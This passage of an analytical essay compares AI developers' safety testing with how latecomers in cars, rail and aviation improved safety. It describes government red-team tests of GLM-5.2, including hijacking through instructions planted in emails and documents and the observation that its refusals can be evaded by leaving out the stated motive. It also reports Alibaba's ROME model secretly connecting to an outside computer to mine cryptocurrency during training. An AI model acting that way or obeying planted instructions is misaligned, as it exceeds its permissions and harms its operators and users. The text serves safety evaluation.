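| Mistral Large 3 | 40% | 100% | 90.9% | 58.6% |

High scores are good in the first column of results and bad in the other three. (The institute's description of the virology test suggests the opposite, but it averages those figures with others where lower is better, so they must be the share of questions the model answered.)

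GLM-5.1 refused more of the ordinary forbidden requests than any other model, and lied slightly less than Claude. It also answered nearly every expert question on dangerous viruses. One would expect roughly this pattern from a company whose legal duties mostly concern content. Mistral, which has no such duty, refused only 40% of the forbidden requests.

Refusal rates on the virology questions don't track developers' compute. Google's Gemini answered almost everything, as the Chinese models did, while Grok refused more than half the questions despite xAI's failing grade. Developers seem to block these questions only if they specifically decide to, and even Google, one of the companies with the most compute, can fail to do so.

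#### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The most detailed government test of a constrained developer's safeguards is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, so the results don't reflect any filters on Z.ai's hosted service.

One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a simulated office and planted malicious instructions in its email, calendar and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one for each situation. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had software search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. This second test used only one malicious task, so it is weaker evidence.

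CAISI also sent the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, with no stated bad intent, and it never refused. Its safeguards seem to respond more to how a request sounds than to what the model is doing, so an attacker can get around them by leaving out the motive.

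On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. All these results are a best case, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber skills, agent security or safeguards. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is probably deliberate, so Z.ai likely trained and tested for it without publishing the results. It had a commercial reason to do so, because customers want agents that ignore instructions in hostile emails.

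#### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI tracks models over time. Its first report, summarized in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. It combined benchmarks of dangerous capability with benchmarks of safety in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. A model's risk index rises when the model becomes more capable without becoming safer.

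The highest index on record rose over the year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The index for GPT and Claude models stayed low throughout. The index for DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in the three misuse areas, so two constrained developers improved while still short of chips. The index rose sharply for Grok in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biology, although Tencent is one of China's richest technology companies.

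Weak safeguards were common across the industry. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 in a test with 31 jailbreak methods. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall but did worse on biology.

In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control had stalled. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

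Little of this independent testing comes from the Chinese government. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that China's counterpart to the UK and US institutes didn't appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself. Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed, does run such tests. It published a risk management framework with Concordia AI in 2025, along with test results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates both.

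### The record by developer

The table combines the index with the test results and technical reports described so far. It adds Moonshot, whose K3 model UK AISI and CAISI tested after launch. "None known" means nobody has published evidence of the work.

| Developer | Dangerous capability evaluations | Safety framework | Outside testing before release | Safeguards | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
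| DeepSeek | None known for V4 | None | None known | Filter on its hosted service, open weights | Some, on agents that cheat in training |
| Z.ai | Mentioned for GLM-5 without details | None | None, by its own account | Refuses openly malicious requests, open weights | Some, built into products |
| Moonshot | In-house hacking test of K3.1 Pro | None known, but a stated principle for open releases | K3 only, after launch but before the weights came out | Removed security data from later training, open weights | Comparison with and without that data |
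| Alibaba | None known | None | None known | Strong refusals, best model closed | Free safety filters, a report on an agent that misbehaved |
| Mistral | None known | None | None known | Weakest benchmark results, open weights | None that reviewers credited |
| xAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, deception | Published, with little binding force | None described | Blocks many virology questions, weak for agents | Little evidence of any |
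| Meta | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Published | Several companies | Added protection against chemical and biological misuse | Some, with recent interest in severe risks |

The misbehaving agent in Alibaba's entry is ROME, an experimental model with 30 billion parameters. During training, it opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's chips to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The company's firewall detected this before the researchers noticed. Alibaba then described the incident in a research paper, which is useful safety work even though it started as an accident.

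Constrained developers usually train their models to refuse openly harmful requests. The Chinese companies among them also filter political content and label AI-generated material, as Chinese law requires. Constrained developers usually don't publish dangerous capability evaluations, a safety framework with thresholds, results from outside tests before release or a whistleblowing policy, and they usually don't offer a bug bounty for model behavior.

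A shortage of compute doesn't explain most of these gaps well, since written policies need no chips and a bug bounty needs very few. Government institutes have tested Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 using their own staff, so giving them access a few weeks earlier would mainly require time from Moonshot and Z.ai. A lack of money is also no longer much of an excuse for Z.ai, which investors valued at about $65 billion in July 2026. A serious testing program would cost roughly $4 million a year.

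*K2-Horizon* (2026) shows that a small organization outside the leading group can run and publish a large safety evaluation of its rivals' models as well as its own. It comes from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The institute tested six models, the smallest with 0.9 billion parameters, and scored 16,458 answers from each on 88 safety tasks. It also ran 311 tasks with agents, including some with hidden hostile instructions and some with requests that become more harmful over several rounds. For comparison, it ran the same tests on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These tests measure whether a model misbehaves, so they don't fill the gap in dangerous capability evaluations.

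### Criticism of the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This affects what the index measures, since one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call, organized by the institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company can test carefully and still disagree with that policy.

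Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models even though businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need. It also described open models as a check on the power of a few companies. The complaint has some merit, since companies score lower on one indicator if they release weights without protection against retraining. But they score higher on another if they let users run models privately, and most of the other indicators have nothing to do with openness. Mistral could publish a framework and test results for an open model, and the Abu Dhabi institute has already published such results.

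The grades are also less precise than two decimal places suggest. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, not every reviewer graded every area, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The report gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in one place and C+ in another. Its recommendations for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are identical word for word, which suggests that reviewers had little specific information about each company. The differences among the companies scoring between 0.33 and 0.88 probably matter less than the gap between them and the top three.

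### Leaders' retreats from earlier pledges

The standard set by the top three developers is itself changing. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary, but in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy it promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

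These four companies have more compute than any other developer in the index, so a shortage of chips can't explain why they backed down. Competition is the more likely reason, and some of them cite it in their own conditions. Reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade because it defines risks and thresholds in more detail than the others.

The retreats also affect the argument that followers can copy the leaders. A developer that copied Anthropic's policy today would be making a weaker promise than Anthropic made in 2023. And once a leader's precautions depend on what its competitors do, a follower without a framework gives the leader a reason to relax those precautions.

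## How latecomers in other industries treated safety

AI developers have short histories, so it is hard to tell whether a follower that neglects safety today will keep neglecting it. Some latecomers in older industries have left decades of test results and accident reports. Chinese carmakers, China's high-speed railways and Korean Air all grew quickly while learning from more experienced rivals, failed badly in public, and later became much safer. Their records help show when they did the safety work and who forced them to do it.

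### Three ways to catch up

Gerschenkron (1962) argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* that late industrializers don't simply repeat what the pioneers did, though he agreed that Germany had broadly followed England's path. Latecomers can borrow technology that others have developed, and they rely more on banks or the state to raise capital. The further behind a country starts, the more coercive those institutions tend to be.

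Lee and Lim (2001), in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, distinguished three ways Korean industries tried to catch up with the leading companies. Makers of personal computers and machine tools followed the leaders' path step by step. Memory chip makers skipped stages and went straight to recent technology. Mobile phone makers created a new path by adopting CDMA, a digital standard the leading companies did not yet use.

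*Economics of technological leapfrogging* (Lee, 2019) compares the routes a latecomer can take. Old technology is cheap and its owners sell it willingly, but it confines the latecomer to the low end of the market. A company that skips stages needs current technology, which the leaders may refuse to license. A new path avoids the leaders' patents, but the latecomer may bet on the wrong technology or find no buyers. Before the US settled on a digital television standard, Korean television makers reduced the risk of betting on the wrong one by having different companies work on different candidates.

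Lee writes about growth, not safety, but the three routes probably differ in safety too. The leaders have had years to find the faults in an old design that a latecomer copies, while a company that creates a new path has to find the faults itself. Constrained AI developers mix the routes by training much the same kind of model as the leaders, using distillation to skip some of the trial and error, and inventing new designs to save compute.

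### Why Samsung chose memory chips

Lee advises latecomers to start with technologies in which knowledge quickly goes out of date, because the leaders' experience is worth less there. In memory chips, for example, a new generation with four times the capacity arrived roughly every three years. Samsung skipped the early generations, licensed a design from the American company Micron, and announced a working 64-kilobit chip in 1983. About ten years later it was the world's largest maker of DRAM, the main memory in computers.

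DRAM chips are also standardized, so a computer maker could switch suppliers without redesigning its product. Samsung could compete on price and manufacturing quality, whereas a new processor would have needed software written for it. Coding models appeal to AI developers today for a similar reason, because a customer can test a cheaper model on its own programs and switch with little effort.

The disadvantage for safety is that knowledge about hazards can go out of date as quickly as the technology. A test that last year's coding agent failed may be too easy to show what this year's agent can do.

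Memory chips rarely hurt the people who buy them, but making them involves toxic chemicals. In 2007 Hwang Yu-mi, a 22-year-old who had worked in a Samsung chip plant, died of leukemia. Her father started a campaign that many other sick workers joined. In 2018 Samsung apologized for failing to manage health risks properly and agreed to compensate workers, although it is still disputed how many of the illnesses the plants caused. Samsung had led the memory market since the early 1990s, so a lack of money can't explain why the settlement took 11 years, but it may have mattered that the people getting sick were workers rather than customers.

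### Chinese cars and European crash tests

In 2005 the German motoring club ADAC crash-tested a Landwind, a Chinese off-road vehicle that an importer had begun selling in Europe. One side of the car's front hit a barrier at 64 km/h, as in the tests run by Euro NCAP, Europe's main crash-rating program. The passenger compartment collapsed. ADAC concluded that the driver would probably have died and called the result the worst in its 20 years of crash testing.

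ADAC's result was not an official Euro NCAP rating, and the importer replied with a second test, at 56 km/h, in which the car met the legal standard. Crash energy grows with the square of speed, and ADAC's faster test involved about 30% more of it, so the car could be legal and still do terribly in the test that buyers read about.

Two years later the Brilliance BS6, a Chinese sedan, got one star out of five in another ADAC test. Brilliance reinforced the body, and the new version got three stars within months, so at least some of the weakness was evidently easy to fix once someone had measured it.

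China started its own crash-rating program in 2006, and the carmaker Geely bought Volvo, a company known for safety, in 2010. The European results then improved quickly:

| Year | Car | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Landwind | ADAC's worst in 20 years |
| 2007 | Brilliance BS6 | 1 star, then 3 after reinforcement |
| 2011 | Geely Emgrand EC7 and MG6 | 4 stars each |
| 2013 | Qoros 3 | 5 stars |
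| 2022 | Ora Funky Cat | 5 stars, best small family car of the year |

Euro NCAP made its tests stricter over this period, so the cars' safety improved more than their star ratings suggest. The carmakers made these improvements without any legal requirement because they wanted to sell in Europe, where buyers and journalists look up the ratings.

Chinese carmakers were also getting richer and hiring experienced European engineers, so the ratings don't fully explain the improvement. But the cars sold in other countries suggest that the ratings mattered. Around the time Geely earned four stars in Europe, Latin America's rating program gave zero stars to its small CK 1, which Geely sold there without airbags. Nissan, an established carmaker, also got zero stars from that program in 2013 for the Tsuru, an old model it still sold in Mexico. Both companies knew how to build safer cars, but they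 built what each market demanded.

### China's high-speed railways

China opened its first full high-speed rail line in 2008 and within three years had the world's longest high-speed network. On July 23, 2011, one train ran into another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring 172.

Railway Gazette, a trade journal, describes how the crash happened, based on the official report. During a lightning storm, a fuse failed in a signal unit called the LKD2-T1. Railway signals should show red when they fail, but this unit showed green. A train then stopped on a stretch of track where the faulty circuits could not detect it. The control center's display showed that stretch as empty, so the dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains, let a second train proceed. After more than seven minutes, the first driver got his train moving again, and it reappeared on the display. The second train hit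 it less than a minute later.

The signal unit that failed in the Wenzhou train crash was a new Chinese design. According to Han, a journalist with China Features, investigators found that the institute responsible had no formal team to develop it and never assessed it thoroughly. The Ministry of Railways then allowed it to be installed before it had been tested sufficiently. Xin (2011), in *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*, adds that the ministry had broken its rules on bidding and technical examination, and that the government decided to punish 54 people. Investigators found both trains in working order. The trains came from established Bombardier and Kawasaki designs, so China had less experience to borrow for the signal unit than for the trains.

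Dong's (2012) MIT thesis examined the whole organization as well as the equipment. She found that nobody had systematically analyzed the hazards or properly enforced safe design, and that the ministry seemed to have no clear policy on trading performance against safety. Her main recommendation was a professional train safety authority at the highest level.

The ministry could have afforded to test the signal unit. It was investing hundreds of billions of yuan a year, much of it borrowed, and the test would have cost a tiny fraction of that. *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012) reports that the government admitted it had expanded the network too quickly. The ministry looks more like a developer that skips tests to meet a release date than one that can't pay for them.

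#### What changed after Wenzhou

The best-known response to the crash was to slow the trains down. *Bullet trains told to reduce speed* (Wang, 2011) reports that trains designed for 350 km/h would run at 300, and those designed for 250 at 200. The government also suspended approval of new lines. But the ministry had already announced a 300 km/h limit in April, three months before the crash (AFP, *China slows down high-speed trains*, 2011). The previous minister had just lost his job over alleged bribes, and the Carnegie Endowment attributes the April decision largely to fears that corruption had made the new lines unsafe.

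Speed didn't cause the Wenzhou collision either, since neither train was going faster than 99 km/h. Replacing the faulty equipment dealt with the cause much more directly. Xin reports that the ministry recalled all of it and modified the controls on three lines. The ministry also planned to cut rail investment by 15% in 2012, but its debts had reached 2.1 trillion yuan, so it might have had to cut anyway.

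In 2013 China abolished its railway ministry and separated the company that runs the trains from the agency that regulates them. *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019), a World Bank study, describes the safety system since then. A new line goes through five stages of acceptance, including repeated runs by a test train at different speeds, and formal acceptance usually comes only after a year of trial operation. Each morning a train checks the line before the first passenger service. The operating company still organizes the safety assessment that determines whether a line can open, so the separation isn't complete.

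China's high-speed rail has had a very good passenger safety record since Wenzhou, and improving safety evidently didn't require China to keep trains slow or stop building. There has been no other high-speed crash on the scale of Wenzhou, though a train derailed after a landslide in 2022, killing its driver. China's state news agency Xinhua reports in *Beijing-Shanghai high-speed rail serves over 2.3 billion passenger trips* (2026) that the network had passed 50,000 km by June 2026, and that people had taken more than 2.3 billion trips on the Beijing–Shanghai line since it opened 15 years earlier. Trains returned to 350 km/h in 2017, according to *China Just Relaunched the World's Fastest Train* (Bach, 2017).

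The record for other kinds of harm is less clear. ChinaFile's *Why China Doesn't Publish Fatal Train Crash Data* (2016) reports that disputes between the operator and the regulator kept some fatal rail accidents of 2015 from the public. Several of the operator's employees knew of accidents that year that each killed three to ten people. In November 2025 an inspection train in Kunming killed 11 maintenance workers who had entered a work area without proper authorization. The regulator blamed safety violations and management failures, according to People's Daily's *Probe finds safety violations behind fatal railway accident in SW China* (2026). Workers' deaths are easier to overlook than a crash that kills passengers, which the public quickly learns about.

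### Korean Air

On August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill while approaching the airport on Guam. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Boeing 747-300*.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated because Guam is American territory. It found that the captain had not properly briefed or flown a type of approach in which the instruments don't guide the plane down a continuous slope. The first officer and flight engineer failed to check his work. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate crew training contributed.

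Guam had a system to warn controllers when a plane was too low, but the FAA, the American regulator, had deliberately restricted it because of concerns about its reliability. The NTSB's *Controlled flight into terrain, Korean Air Flight 801, Boeing 747-300, HL7468* lists both South Korean and American oversight among the safety issues.

Korean Air's safety did not improve quickly after its crash on Guam. On April 15, 1999, one of its cargo planes crashed after taking off from Shanghai. Delta Air Lines then ended its codeshare with the airline, an arrangement in which one airline sells seats on another's flights as its own (Aviation Week's *Delta Ends Korean Air Code Share After MD-11 Crash*). Air France and Air Canada suspended theirs. South Korea's president publicly criticized Korean Air's management, and its founder stepped down as chairman. In December, another of its cargo planes crashed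 near London Stansted, killing all four people on board.

After Stansted, the airline reviewed all its training and safety procedures, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet. In 2000 it put a former Delta executive in charge of flight operations. In 2001 the FAA downgraded its rating of South Korea's safety oversight, which delayed the return of the codeshares. The FAA restored the rating late that year. Ionides, also writing for FlightGlobal, reports that Delta and Air France carried out a joint audit in late 2001. They agreed to resume codesharing the following spring.

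Korean Air had no fatal crashes for at least 25 years after Stansted. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from its partner airlines, because the government, regulators and Korean Air's own losses also pushed it to improve. But the partners had unusual influence because they understood aviation well enough to judge an audit, and Korean Air lost passengers for as long as they suspended their partnerships.

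### How AI differs

The cases differ in who gets hurt, who can see the danger, who can refuse the product, and whether the maker can fix what it has already sold. The AI columns concern severe misuse, such as a cyberattack with a model's help:

| | Chinese cars in Europe | High-speed rail | Korean Air | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets hurt | Mostly people in the car | Passengers and staff | Passengers and crew | Mostly strangers | Mostly strangers |
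| Who can see the danger | Anyone who buys and crashes one | The ministry and its suppliers | Auditors and regulators | The developer and testers it lets in | Anyone with enough chips, after release |
| Who can refuse the product | Buyers and importers | Passengers who have another way to travel | Passengers, partner airlines, foreign regulators | Customers, but not victims | Users and hosting companies, but not victims |
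| Can the maker fix it later | Yes, by recall | Yes | Yes, by retraining or grounding | Yes, often within hours | No |

#### Harm to people who aren't customers

Car buyers and airline passengers have an obvious reason to avoid a dangerous product, but severe AI misuse mostly hurts people who aren't customers. This makes it more like the illnesses among Samsung's chip workers than the safety problems of the Landwind. Those workers waited many years for a resolution, even though Samsung's customers were happy.

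Car ratings suggest a way to get companies to protect people who aren't their customers. Since 2009, Euro NCAP has included pedestrian protection in a car's overall stars, so a carmaker that wants five stars to attract buyers has to protect pedestrians too. An AI rating could similarly combine a model's resistance to hijacking, which customers already want, with safeguards against its use for weapons and cyberattacks. This would work only if buyers cared about the overall grade, and few seem to choose an AI model that way yet.

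#### Seeing the danger before an accident

ADAC needed only one car and a wall to crash-test the Landwind. Models with open weights are almost as easy to test, and CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 on its own servers without Z.ai's help. A model offered only as a hosted service is closer to the signal unit in the Wenzhou train crash, where the organization that could have found the fault was also in a hurry to use the equipment.

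Early testing matters more for open-weight models than for cars. A car model sells over several years, so a bad crash-test result soon after launch still protects most of its buyers. Anyone can download an open-weight model on the day it is released. A bad test result after that may persuade careful companies not to use the model, but it won't deter criminals.

AI tests are also harder to interpret than crash tests. Engineers have decades of accident data that relate the forces on a crash-test dummy to human injuries. Nobody can yet convert a model's score on a hacking test into an expected number of successful attacks. A developer can therefore dispute a language model's poor safety result more easily than a carmaker can dispute a collapsed passenger compartment.

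#### Who could play Delta's part

The victims of a cyberattack can't choose which model the attacker uses, but others can refuse to do business with the model's developer. The closest counterparts to Delta are the cloud companies that rent out access to open-weight models and the software companies that build products on them. Both kinds of company have technical staff who can read a test report. Cursor, for example, could ask Moonshot for tests of dangerous capabilities before building on the next Kimi model.

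Delta had stronger reasons to act than a company that uses Kimi to write code. It was selling seats on Korean Air's planes to its own passengers, who could have died in a crash. Someone else's hacking doesn't put the coding company's customers in that kind of danger, so the company probably wouldn't ask for better safety without a legal duty, an insurer's demand or a public scandal. Refusing to use a model also has less effect when its weights are open, because criminals can keep using the copies they have. The developer can still lose revenue and reputation, which would matter for its next model.

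#### Fixing what is already in use

Each of the three latecomers reformed after a failure and could still correct its product. China's railway ministry replaced the signal equipment, and Korean Air could retrain its pilots before they flew again. A developer of open-weight models can't correct a model it has already released, so its reforms can improve only the next one.

This matters less for some dangers than others. Companies can patch the software flaws that an old model knows how to exploit, so the model gradually becomes less useful to attackers. Dangerous biological knowledge may stay useful for much longer, because human vulnerability to disease can't be fixed the way software can. The argument for testing open-weight models before release is therefore strongest where defenses improve slowly.

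Slow reform is another problem. The first Chinese car to earn five stars in Europe came eight years after the Landwind test, and Korean Air's new codeshare with Delta came almost five years after the Guam crash. A developer that released a major model every six months would release 16 in eight years. If all of them were open-weight and only the last met the higher standard, the developer would have no way to recall the other 15.

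### Why famous recoveries mislead

The three cases aren't a fair sample. People remember Korean Air partly because it recovered. Adam Air, an Indonesian airline that started flying in 2003, lost a plane on New Year's Day 2007 with 102 people on board. It closed the following year. A study of surviving airlines would leave it out and make reform look more common than it is.

Careful latecomers can fail too. A Qoros car earned the highest Euro NCAP score of any tested in 2013, but the company sold few cars and eventually stopped making them. Safety wasn't enough to save Qoros, though it didn't necessarily cause the failure. A constrained AI developer may reasonably worry that customers would admire its safety tests but still buy a cheaper model.

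Leaders have accidents too. A high-speed train derailed at Eschede, Germany, in 1998, killing 101 people. A commuter train derailment in Japan in 2005 killed 107 people by the official count, more than twice as many as died at Wenzhou. Seven months before Delta left its partnership with Korean Air, a plane flown by Swissair, another Delta partner, crashed and killed all 229 people on board. Boeing, a long-established manufacturer, rushed out its 737 MAX to match a new Airbus, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

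Comparing death rates is fairer than comparing famous accidents. China's high-speed trains carried over 7 billion passengers in their first decade, according to Lawrence and colleagues, so the 40 deaths at Wenzhou amount to about one for every 175 million trips. Japan's Shinkansen carried 11 billion passengers over 50 years, and no passenger died in a collision or derailment. By this measure China, the latecomer, did worse, but the whole difference is due to one crash.

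A better study would list every company in an industry at a fixed date, including those that later closed, and compare the accident rates of richer and poorer companies. It would also have to account for each company's regulators and markets, which the Geely and Nissan results suggest can matter more than its wealth or how early it entered the industry.
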